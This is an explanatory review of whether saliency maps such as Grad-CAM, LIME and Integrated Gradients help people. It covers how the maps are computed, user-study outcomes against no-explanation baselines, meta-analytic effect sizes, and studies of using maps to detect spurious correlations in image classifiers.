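# Do saliency maps help people? Benefits, null effects and costs against no-explanation baselines

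## What is a saliency map, and what is it compared with?

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image most influenced an AI model's output. When a model labels a photograph "lighthouse", the map may show the tower in red, meaning it strongly influenced the label, and the sky in blue. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Radiology and industrial fault detection are typical settings. For example, an inspector who learns that a model has flagged a part will often want to know where on the part the fault is.

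An attribution method is an algorithm that computes a saliency map from a model and an input. The most common methods date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have since run experiments in which people do a task with and without the maps. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on what the maps are for or which question a given map is supposed to answer. For example, a map could be meant to explain why the model chose "husky", or why it chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". This complicates any test of usefulness, because a map can only help with a task that calls for the information in it.

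### From pixels to a score, and back

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its input is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. Most of the experiments used convolutional neural networks. In these networks, small filters slide across the grid and produce feature maps, which are coarser grids whose values record how strongly a pattern occurs at each place. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to larger structures such as an ear or a wheel. The final layers combine the feature maps into one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest number is the model's answer, and that number usually serves as its confidence score.

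An attribution method starts from the score of one class and works out how that score depends on the regions of the image. It does this either by using calculus to find how much the score would change if a given value rose slightly, or by altering the image and recording what happens to the score.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, takes the first route. It is also the method that matters most here: Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies, found it in 57 per cent of them. The user picks a class *c*, say "tiger cat", and a convolutional layer, normally the last one, where the feature maps respond to whole parts of objects but still keep the layout of the image. Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of the raw class score *y^c* (before the softmax) with respect to every value in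 every feature map *A^k* of that layer. Averaging these gradients over all *Z* positions *i, j* of a feature map gives a single weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A large positive weight means that a stronger response of this feature map would raise the score for "tiger cat". The next step adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative result to zero (the function ReLU does this):

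$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears, with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to grass, with a weight of −0.2. Where the ear map has the value 4 and the grass map the value 1, the weighted sum is 1.8, and the position is highlighted. Where the ear map is 0 and the grass map is 3, the sum is −0.6, which is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes.

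The resulting map is coarse. In VGG, a network common at the time, the last layer has 14 × 14 positions, so in an image 224 pixels wide each position corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Stretching this grid to the size of the image produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM. The sum also merges all feature maps into one value per position, so users learn, as Müller puts it, where the model's evidence lies but not what the model does with it. For example, a bright patch on a cat's head does not show whether the ears, the stripes or the colour of the fur raised the score.

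*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a black image to the real one, accumulating the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between that pixel's real value and black. The resulting pixel values add up exactly to the difference between the class scores of the real and black images.

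*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides an image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), greys out many random selections of them and records the model's output each time. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches stayed visible, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image. It displays the patches that most increase the linear model's prediction for the class.

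These methods are old for the field but still in use. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies how the choice of patches affects LIME on images of documents, and *ShapBPT* (2026) compares a new method with both LIME and Grad-CAM.

### The forms a map can take

An attribution method produces numbers, which can be displayed in several ways. The usual form is a heatmap, a colour scale laid over the image or placed beside it. Researchers have also drawn outlines or boxes around the relevant region, dimmed or blurred the rest, or left only a few patches visible. Müller shows one photograph of a lighthouse, first under a Grad-CAM heatmap and then reduced to the most relevant 5 per cent of its area according to three different methods. The three reduced images look quite different from one another.

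Turning a graded map into such a mask requires a cut-off above which a pixel counts as relevant. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe two ways of using these masks in experiments. Researchers can show only the relevant areas and see whether people still recognise the image, or hide those areas and see whether recognition suffers. Unlike a heatmap, both procedures take information away. If a person can name a lighthouse from 5 per cent of its pixels, the method picked recognisable pixels. This doesn't show whether the same person would do better with a heatmap over the full photograph than with the photograph alone, a comparison closer to how people would use a map in practice.

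Drawing a saliency map also involves smaller decisions. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used Integrated Gradients and had to merge the three colour channels into one value per pixel and cap the colour scale at the 98th percentile. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tried Integrated Gradients in a pilot but dropped it because they judged the maps too noisy for users.

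### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Experiments use two broad kinds of task. AI-focused tasks, such as predicting the model's answer or detecting that it relies on the wrong feature, are about the model. Image-focused tasks, such as naming a bird or deciding whether a lesion is present, are about the picture.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of an AI-focused task. In a training phase, participants saw images with the model's answers and, in some groups, saliency maps. They then had to predict, without the maps, how the model would classify new images. A response was correct if it matched the model's answer, even when the model was wrong. The test left out the maps because a visible map could give away the answer.

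Chu and colleagues gave participants an image-focused task: guessing people's ages from photographs of their faces. The researchers compared each guess with the person's true age. The model's guess, when shown, was only an aid.

The line between image-focused and model-focused tasks is not always clear. Nguyen and colleagues showed people an image, the model's label (such as "lorikeet") and sometimes a map, and asked whether the label was correct. People can answer by recognising the bird or by judging the model, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the task as a measure of both. Müller classifies it as image-focused.

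Results from one kind of task may not carry over to the other. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals and two forms of explanation, similar example meals and lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Neither is a saliency map. Among people who had to predict the AI's decision about the fat content, 62 per cent preferred the examples, but in a different group, who had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues think this is probably because people have to study the explanations to predict the AI's decision, but may skip them if they only want the right answer.

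### What the map competes with

Saying that a saliency map helps means that people do better with it than in some other condition. Researchers have used several comparison conditions.

- In the *unaided baseline*, people do the task with no AI help at all.
- In the *AI-only baseline*, they see the AI's answer but no explanation.
- A stricter version of the AI-only baseline adds the *confidence score*. A score of 0.35 already warns the user that the answer may be wrong, and the map then has to contribute something beyond this warning.
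- *Chance* can mean random guessing, which yields 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, or image regions that a computer has picked at random.
- A *substitute map* looks like a saliency map but does not come from the model whose answers people see.

The trial by Chu and colleagues, with 1,058 participants, includes most of these comparisons. One group guessed ages unaided, and another saw the model's guess. Three more groups saw the same guess with either a genuine map, a map from a second model deliberately trained on photographs whose background brightness correlated with age, or a map of random blobs near the border of the picture. The guess came from the same good model in all four groups that saw one, so any difference between those groups must come from the maps.

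The substitute map controls for effects that have nothing to do with the model. A coloured overlay may make people look longer or point them to the main object. Colin and colleagues therefore gave one group maps of bottom-up saliency, an older notion from vision science of what stands out in an image by itself. Nguyen and colleagues used a program that highlights the most prominent object without regard to the classifier. If people do equally well with such a map, any benefit of the model's own map can't be credited to what it reveals about the model.

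Of these comparisons, map versus AI-only baseline, with or without a confidence score, best isolates the effect of the explanation. A comparison with the unaided baseline also includes the effect of seeing the AI's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues give "AI-only" a different meaning from the baseline defined above. They use it for a system with no person in it, which accepts a label whenever its confidence reaches a threshold (0.55 for their general image set). Comparing against that system shows whether the person adds anything to the machine.

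### Measuring help

The most common outcome measure is accuracy, which is the share of correct responses or, for quantities such as age, the size of the error. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who trained with maps by that of a baseline group who trained without them, so 1 means no difference and 1.2 means a fifth more correct predictions. Some studies also record time. In the age trial, people spent 5.9 seconds per image with the genuine map and 5.2 seconds with the model's guess alone.

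A third measure is agreement with the AI. Chu and colleagues call it trust and compute it as the distance between a person's guess and the model's. Agreement is harder to interpret than accuracy or time, because more agreement is good when the AI is right but harmful when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI is called overreliance.

A benefit is better performance with the map than in the baseline, and a cost is worse performance. A null effect means that the study did not detect a difference, which does not show that there is none. Chu and colleagues collected about 828 guesses per group, which gave them a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year. They could easily have missed an improvement of three months.

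Ratings do not belong on this list because they can show that people find a map clear, but not that they work better with it. Studies still collect them. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave sufficient information and whether they trusted the classification. For *ShapBPT*, 20 people ranked four kinds of map by helpfulness, and the paper recommends the winner as a default while acknowledging that the study is small. There is direct evidence that people can rate an explanation more highly even when they perform worse with it. In the meal experiment, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more than the examples, but when the AI was wrong they gave the correct answer in only 48 per cent of cases with the lists, against 63 per cent with the examples. In the age trial, participants rated how understandable and reasonable the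 maps were on a seven-point scale. The genuine maps received 5.37, and random blobs unrelated to the face received 4.71.

Even accuracy can be misleading if a study reports only an overall figure. In this invented example, people see 100 images, each with an AI's answer, and decide whether to accept or reject each answer. The AI is right on 80 of the images.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
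| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 78 | 78 |
| Answers accepted in total | 78 | 90 |

The overall effect is null because the maps lead to six more correct judgments when the AI is right and six fewer when it is wrong. Overreliance rises from 10 of the 20 wrong answers to 16. Researchers who recorded only agreement would find an increase from 78 to 90 and might present it as a success. Both groups do slightly worse than someone who accepts every answer without looking, who would be correct 80 times.

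The null result also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accept and reject at the same rates as before, but the AI is right on 95 images. Maps then raise the number of correct judgments from about 83 to about 89. If the AI is right on 50, maps lower it from about 68 to about 56. Experimenters often choose this proportion. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, drew equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and deliberately manipulated images. They then reweighted the results for the unmanipulated images to match how often correct and incorrect classifications occur in the full image set.

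## How often do studies find a benefit, no effect or a cost?

Null effects are the most common result. Müller's review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, and 47 of these studies compared saliency maps with a baseline without explanations. Of the 47, 70.2 per cent found at least one null effect, 55.3 per cent found at least one benefit and 29.8 per cent found at least one cost.

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can report several outcomes. For example, Sayres and colleagues (2019) gave physicians saliency maps for retinal photographs. The maps raised diagnostic accuracy when an eye disease was present, lowered it when the disease was absent and made no difference overall, so the study counts under all three headings.

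Earlier reviews of user studies in explainable AI combined studies of text, tables and images, and usually included at most a handful of experiments on how saliency maps affect performance. Müller's review is therefore more useful here, but its totals depend on how Müller selected and coded the studies.

### How the review gathered its studies

Müller searched four databases in February 2024 with terms for user studies, explainability, saliency maps, neural networks and image classification. Google Scholar alone returned 3,720 results. Müller went through the full texts of the first 200 and chose from the next 300 by title and text preview. Abstracts helped little because they often leave out that a paper contains a user study and almost never mention whether the study measured performance.

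Of the 52 publications, 14 came from this systematic search, 16 from the reference lists of publications already in the collection, and 22 from earlier work, looser searches and citation tracking. A second team using the same search terms would probably collect a somewhat different set.

To be included in Müller's review, a study had to apply a real attribution method to a real deep neural network, show people images, measure their performance and include a comparison condition. Müller left out studies that only collected ratings and studies with simulated explanations, in which the experimenters draw the highlights themselves. Müller concedes that excluding simulated explanations may have removed some of the better-designed experiments, since psychologists who can't build neural networks often simulate them. Müller also left out several studies of target detection because they compared AI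 plus maps with no AI, which makes it impossible to tell what the maps contributed.

The 68 studies were included regardless of quality, even if they had small samples or missing statistics. Only 52.9 per cent reported any statistical analysis of their performance data. In the others, a "benefit" may be an untested difference between two averages.

The studies date from 2016 to 2024, mostly after 2020. At least 61.8 per cent used laypeople, mostly recruited through Amazon's crowdworking platform, while 8.8 per cent used experts in the subject of the images. Most studies (69.1 per cent) used general collections of everyday photographs, and six used medical images. About half of the publications mainly presented a new technical method and added a user study. The review's totals therefore come mostly from crowdworkers looking at everyday photographs and are weaker evidence about specialists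 such as radiologists or factory inspectors.

### Outcomes by type of task

Müller's appendix lists every study's task and whether the study found a benefit, a cost or a null effect. The table below is a new count from that list and does not appear in the review. It leaves out two interview studies with AI developers (Balayn et al., 2022; Sun et al., 2023) because interviews do not measure performance against a baseline.

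| Task | Studies | Benefit somewhere | Cost somewhere | Null effect somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 30 | 19 | 8 | 21 |
| Image-focused | 15 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 47 | 26 | 13 | 34 |

The total of 26 benefits matches the 55.3 per cent in Müller's review. The review's other two percentages correspond to 14 costs and 33 null effects, each of which differs by one study from the total here. The difference probably arises because Müller kept the interviews by Balayn and colleagues and instead left out a second study by Sun and colleagues, in which developers worked with the maps. Making the same choice reproduces the review's figures exactly.

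The number of costs could easily be two higher or one lower, because the coding does not always match Müller's summaries. Müller writes that maps sometimes decreased accuracy in two studies by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), but the list has no cost mark for either. A study by Fel and colleagues (2023) has a mark for a cost and none for a null effect, although Müller writes only that the maps did not help.

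Benefits are more common in AI-focused tasks (19 of 30 studies, or 63 per cent) than in image-focused ones (5 of 15, or 33 per cent). With so few studies, this gap could be due to chance. If the type of task made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise about 11 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). That calculation also assumes the studies are independent, which they are not, because the 47 studies come from 35 publications, several of which share authors, images or experimental designs.

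Nine studies found only benefits, 12 found only null effects, one found only a cost, and the remaining 25 had mixed results. Among the 30 studies with AI-focused tasks, the most common pattern was a benefit in some conditions and no effect in others, which occurred in 11 studies. None of the 15 purely image-focused studies had that pattern. Ten of them found no benefit, and seven of those ten found only null effects.

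Three image-focused studies found only benefits, but none of them tested a map as an aid during a decision, which is how people would normally use one. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) used maps to teach people to tell similar classes apart. Lu and colleagues (2021) asked people to name an image from a few visible patches, and people did better with patches chosen by an attribution method than with random ones. The other two studies that found benefits, the retina study and a study of chess moves, also found costs.

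For the two studies in the "both" row, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) compared participants' performance with random guessing. The two benefits therefore show that people could get some information from the maps, but not that they did better with the maps than they would have done with the AI's answer alone.

### Outcomes by what the task demands

Dividing tasks into AI-focused and image-focused is crude, and so is dividing them by their instructions, because tasks with the same instruction can require different thinking. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's answer in three experiments. They found a benefit when people had to notice that the model relied on a misleading feature, and when people had to learn which details it used to tell similar leaves apart. They found no benefit when people had to work out why the model kept confusing two similar species of fox.

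Müller therefore also coded each study by its main cognitive requirement, meaning the kind of thinking the task demands. The next table counts the same 47 studies by this code, with some smaller categories merged.

| What people had to do | Studies | Benefit | Cost | Null effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a bug or bias in the model | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Learn which features separate the classes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
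| Work out which features influence the model's answer | 13 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Interpret features in the image | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Both of the previous two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grade a disease, or tell targets from distractors | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Understand why the model confuses classes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other (partly visible or degraded images, chess) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Results differ much more between these tasks than between AI-focused and image-focused tasks. Maps helped in six of seven studies of bias detection and in all four on learning which features separate classes, but in none of the four on understanding the model's confusions. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where the model's evidence lies, so it should help when the location is enough to answer the question. For example, a highlighted patch of snow can reveal that a model recognises huskies by the snow around them. But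 if a model confuses two foxes that look alike, the map will highlight the fox in either case, which doesn't show why the model confused them.

This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it less strongly than the counts of six out of seven and none out of four suggest. The four studies in which maps never helped come from Shen and Huang (2020), Fel and colleagues, and Colin and colleagues' experiments. The last two teams overlap and used much the same design, so their results are closer to a replication by one group than to independent evidence. They also supply two of the four studies on learning which features separate classes.

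A second problem is that Müller derived the explanatory factors from the studies and their outcomes instead of fixing them in advance. Someone who knows that two similar experiments came out differently will usually find a category that separates them. Müller acknowledges that publications seldom state the cognitive requirement, so readers have to infer it, and that some categories are vague. "Interpreting features", for example, covered image classification tasks that didn't fit a more specific category. The pattern is best treated as a hypothesis that new experiments could test by varying only what the task demands.

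Comparing across studies was the only way to see the influence of the task, because few experiments include more than one task. Within single studies, the type of explanation changed the results more often than any other factor, making a difference in 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies. But 79.4 per cent of the studies varied it, often with several methods at once, so they had many chances to find a difference. Müller warns that simply counting influential factors would exaggerate the influence of explanation type and miss that of the task altogether.

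### Why counting studies is not enough

Müller also cautions against reading too much into the percentages of benefits, costs and null effects. They show how often each outcome occurred, but not how strong or consistent it was. A study with a large benefit in every condition counts the same as one with a slight benefit in one condition out of eight. Statisticians call this vote counting, and it can overstate or understate an effect.

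Small studies tend to miss small effects. Suppose maps improve accuracy by a fifth of the standard deviation between people, and a hundred teams each test this with 50 people per group. Only about 17 teams would find a statistically significant benefit. The rest would report a null effect, and someone counting studies would conclude that maps rarely help, even though the true benefit was the same in every study.

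Studies with many comparisons create the opposite problem. If the maps do nothing and a team makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it still has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one benefit, which is enough for a mark in the benefit column.

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by estimating the effect size in each study and averaging the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Several researchers have done this for explanations of AI output in general, but their meta-analyses included few studies of saliency maps.

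### The size of the average effect

Studies measure performance on different scales, so their results need a common unit before anyone can average them. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A correction for small samples turns it into a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

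$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores with and without explanations, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. Suppose people who see only the AI's answer get 75 per cent of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A value of 0.1 would then mean explanations raise the average to 76 per cent, and 0.5 would mean they raise it to 80 per cent.

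In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of nine articles. They found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but not significantly better than with AI advice without explanations. According to Müller, only two or three of the studies involved image classification.

Haag carried out two later analyses. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), a workshop paper, pooled 16 studies from 14 articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a journal article, extended this to 33 studies from 27 articles. It compared explained AI advice with no help for about 4,589 participants, and with unexplained AI advice for 7,706. The table gives the pooled differences, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the main results and for each type of explanation.

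| Comparison | Workshop paper, 2024 | Journal article, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice vs unaided | 0.48 [0.21, 0.75] | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] |
| Explained AI advice vs AI-only | 0.09 [−0.01, 0.18] | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] |
| *vs AI-only, by risk of bias* | | |
| Low | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| High | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *vs AI-only, by type of explanation* | | |
| Feature attribution | 0.06 [−0.05, 0.18] | 0.11 [0.02, 0.19] |
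| Example-based | 0.18 [−0.43, 0.80] | 0.07 [−0.14, 0.27] |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 [−0.04, 0.39] | −0.02 [−0.26, 0.21] |

People who see the AI's answer with an explanation do about half a standard deviation better than people working unaided, but less than a tenth of a standard deviation better than people who see the answer alone. Most of the first gain therefore probably comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. The second gain means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with only the AI's answer about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

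Doubling the number of studies left the estimate at 0.09 but narrowed the interval enough to exclude zero, which made the result statistically significant.

### How much the studies disagree

Both analyses use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average of these true effects. How far the effects differ is a separate question. Haag answers it with the statistic *I²*, the share of the variation in results that goes beyond what sampling error would produce:

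$$I^2 = \frac{Q - df}{Q}$$

*Q* measures how far the results scatter around the average, and *df*, the number of comparisons minus one, is the expected value of *Q* if all the studies had the same true effect. For explained advice against AI-only advice, *Q* is 133.48 and *df* is 67, so *I²* is 50 per cent. For the comparison with unaided work, *I²* is 86 per cent, so the average of 0.52 covers very different results. This makes sense because the effect depends on how good the AI is and how badly people do without it.

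Five outliers accounted for most of the variation among the 68 comparisons with AI-only advice. When Haag removed them, *I²* dropped to 15 per cent, while the pooled effect stayed almost the same, at 0.10, so the outliers must have largely cancelled each other out. The remaining 63 results are roughly what one would see if explanations nearly always had the same very small benefit.

Study quality matters more. Haag graded each study with a standard tool for randomised trials, which checks, among other things, how experimenters assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. In the comparison with AI-only advice, the pooled effect was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, not significantly different from zero, and 0.28 in the high-risk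 ones.

The middle group's result is harder to interpret because the article reports an effect of 0.11 as significant but gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. Leaving out only the high-risk studies reduces the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which also includes zero. The evidence for any average benefit of explanations over AI-only advice therefore depends on the weakest studies. The workshop paper, which had half the material, showed the same dependence. A separate test found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

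Müller's review did not exclude or grade studies by quality. If poorly controlled experiments with saliency maps also tend to report larger gains, some of the 26 benefits in the review will be overstated.

### What the averages can say about saliency maps

Neither analysis gives a separate figure for images. The closest category is feature attribution, which includes saliency maps but also highlighted words in hotel reviews and weights for the details of a loan application. In the journal article, its pooled effect is 0.11, and it is the only one of the three explanation types whose effect differs significantly from zero. The differences between the types are well within chance, though, so this does not show that feature attribution is better than the others. The ranking was also different in the workshop paper, where feature attribution had the lowest value of the three. Counterfactual explanations,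 which describe how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, fell from 0.17 in that paper to −0.02 in the journal article.

Only six of the 27 articles in the journal version tested feature attribution on images. According to Haag's summaries, four found that explanations improved performance over AI-only advice. Three of these come from one group of researchers, who asked people to judge whether mushrooms were edible. In the fourth, people had to recognise cities in street photographs. The fifth is Nguyen and colleagues' study, which found no consistent improvement. In the sixth, on spotting rotten strawberries, heatmaps helped with the harder images when people were also told about the AI's reliability and purpose.

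Nguyen and colleagues' study is also the only one of the six in Müller's list. Two of the mushroom studies and the one with street photographs date from 2023, before Müller's search, and all three report benefits. Müller may have missed them or excluded them under the review's rules. If they qualify, the share of image-focused studies with a benefit would rise from 5 of 15 (33%) to 8 of 18 (44%).

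The meta-analyses also leave out the tasks in which saliency maps do best. Haag excluded studies in which people predict the model's answer, which removes many of the AI-focused experiments in the review. Haag also excluded studies in which people see explanations only after a task, as preparation for the next one, which removes teaching with maps as feedback. The 0.09 figure is therefore an estimate for decisions made with the AI's advice on screen, such as approving a loan or naming a bird. It has little bearing on whether a developer can use a map to find a fault in a model.

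For image-focused tasks, the average and the counts are consistent. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Chu and colleagues' age-guessing trial had 1,058 participants across all its groups. If the true benefit of a saliency map is usually this small, most experiments will report a null effect, as 11 of the 15 image-focused studies in the review did. They would do so just as often if the true benefit were zero, so the data cannot distinguish a small benefit from none, but they do make a large general benefit unlikely.

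The pooled figures could also hide overreliance, because Haag averaged only the overall share of correct decisions. Too few studies reported the AI's accuracy for Haag to analyse it separately. Müller's review suggests that this accuracy matters a good deal. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the AI was right, but in AI-focused tasks they helped mainly when it was wrong.

Haag treated AI advice alone and AI advice with a confidence score, a stricter baseline, as the same control condition, which makes the pooled average even harder to interpret.

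The journal article appeared in 2026, but its experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so they do not test whether explanations help people who work with newer models. If the AI is right more often, there are fewer errors for an explanation to expose, and people who simply accept its answers will do better. The average benefit could then shrink further even if the maps improved.

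## Do saliency maps help people find faults in a model?

An image classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a map of the parts of the image it relied on might reveal this. In the best-known test, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

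Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. It was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered both questions again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

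Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students named snow as something the classifier might be using, usually as one guess among several. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

A change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But no separate group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the algorithm worked. The fault was also unusually easy to find. Snow determined nearly every answer, two of the ten photographs revealed the fault, and almost half the students noticed it without help. The experiment is good evidence that a map can strengthen a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it can help people find faults nobody suspects.

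### Five versions of a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of fault. Their 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to be sold.

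The model could name ten breeds, and participants judged it under five conditions:

- *No fault.* The researchers trained the model on ordinary photographs.
- *Spurious correlation.* Each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a highway for the pug. The test photographs had the same backgrounds.
- *Wrong labels.* The researchers randomised the labels of all the training photographs.
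- *Re-initialised weights.* They reset the last layer of the network to random values, which a coding error can also do.
- *Out-of-distribution inputs.* The intact model received breeds that were absent from its training, so none of its ten possible answers could be right.

The maps came from Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Gradient shows how much a small change in each pixel affects the class score. SmoothGrad averages such maps over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. The table gives the paper's mean ratings for three of the conditions.

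| Condition | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious correlation | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Wrong labels | – | 1.31 | 1.94 |

People rated the model with the spurious correlation more than 1.5 points below the intact model when they saw Gradient and SmoothGrad maps. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the intact model, so those maps did not help them tell which model was faulty.

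Of the three models in the table, participants rejected the one with wrong labels most firmly. They also rejected the model with the re-initialised layer and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. They mostly explained these rejections by the models' wrong answers, and hardly ever by the maps. Someone who knows what a pug looks like can see without a map that "Saint Bernard" is wrong. The model with the spurious correlation, however, would mostly have answered correctly, because the test dogs stood in front of the backgrounds it had learned. For this model, a majority of participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

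### Why the kind of fault matters

The maps themselves also carry less information about some faults than about others. Adebayo and colleagues checked this without participants. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. For all 15 attribution methods they tried, the maps closely resembled a reference map of the background. They scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical.

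To test whether maps reveal wrong labels, the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network that had learned the correct label and one from a network that had learned the wrong one. The maps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. This makes sense because a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird still bases its answer on the dog. The map shows the region the network used, but not that the network linked that region to the wrong label.

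Some saliency methods produced almost the same maps after researchers re-initialised a network's upper layers with random values. One was Guided Backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass back through the network. A map that looks the same for a trained and a partly random network can't show that anything is broken. The human study avoided such methods, so they do not explain why its participants ignored the maps.

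To test out-of-distribution inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on clothing, on handwritten digits and on other images. Several methods produced maps that looked alike across the networks, even though the rankings of individual pixels were quite different. A person looking at the coloured shape of a shirt would have little reason to suspect that the network had not been trained on shirts.

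These measurements support the idea that maps help when a fault changes which parts of the image the model uses. The human results are consistent with this idea but are not a clean test of it, because wrong answers were so conspicuous in the other three conditions that even an informative map would have added little. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the model's answers when judging it in a task they know nothing about. For instance, a layperson who sees a wrong diagnosis under an X-ray image cannot tell that it is wrong.

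A more basic limitation is that every participant saw maps, so the study has no AI-only baseline. Its control is the intact model. Some participants may have marked the model down because a pug pasted onto a highway can look odd, even without a map. Müller cites the study as evidence that people with maps are less likely to recommend a biased model, but its design can't show this.

The researchers themselves were also sceptical about the maps, because many participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place but did not reject the model with the spurious correlation as clearly as the models that gave wrong answers. Its median rating was 2 with Gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, and some participants would still have sold it. Their reluctance to reject it is understandable, since they saw it get the breeds right. To find a fault, a tester must both notice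 that a map is strange and conclude that the model will fail elsewhere.

### Telling people what to look for

A second experiment added the missing baseline. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other.

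Participants judged models with and without a planted spurious correlation, using SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's answers. One of the other kinds, TCAV, scores how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

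| What people saw | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
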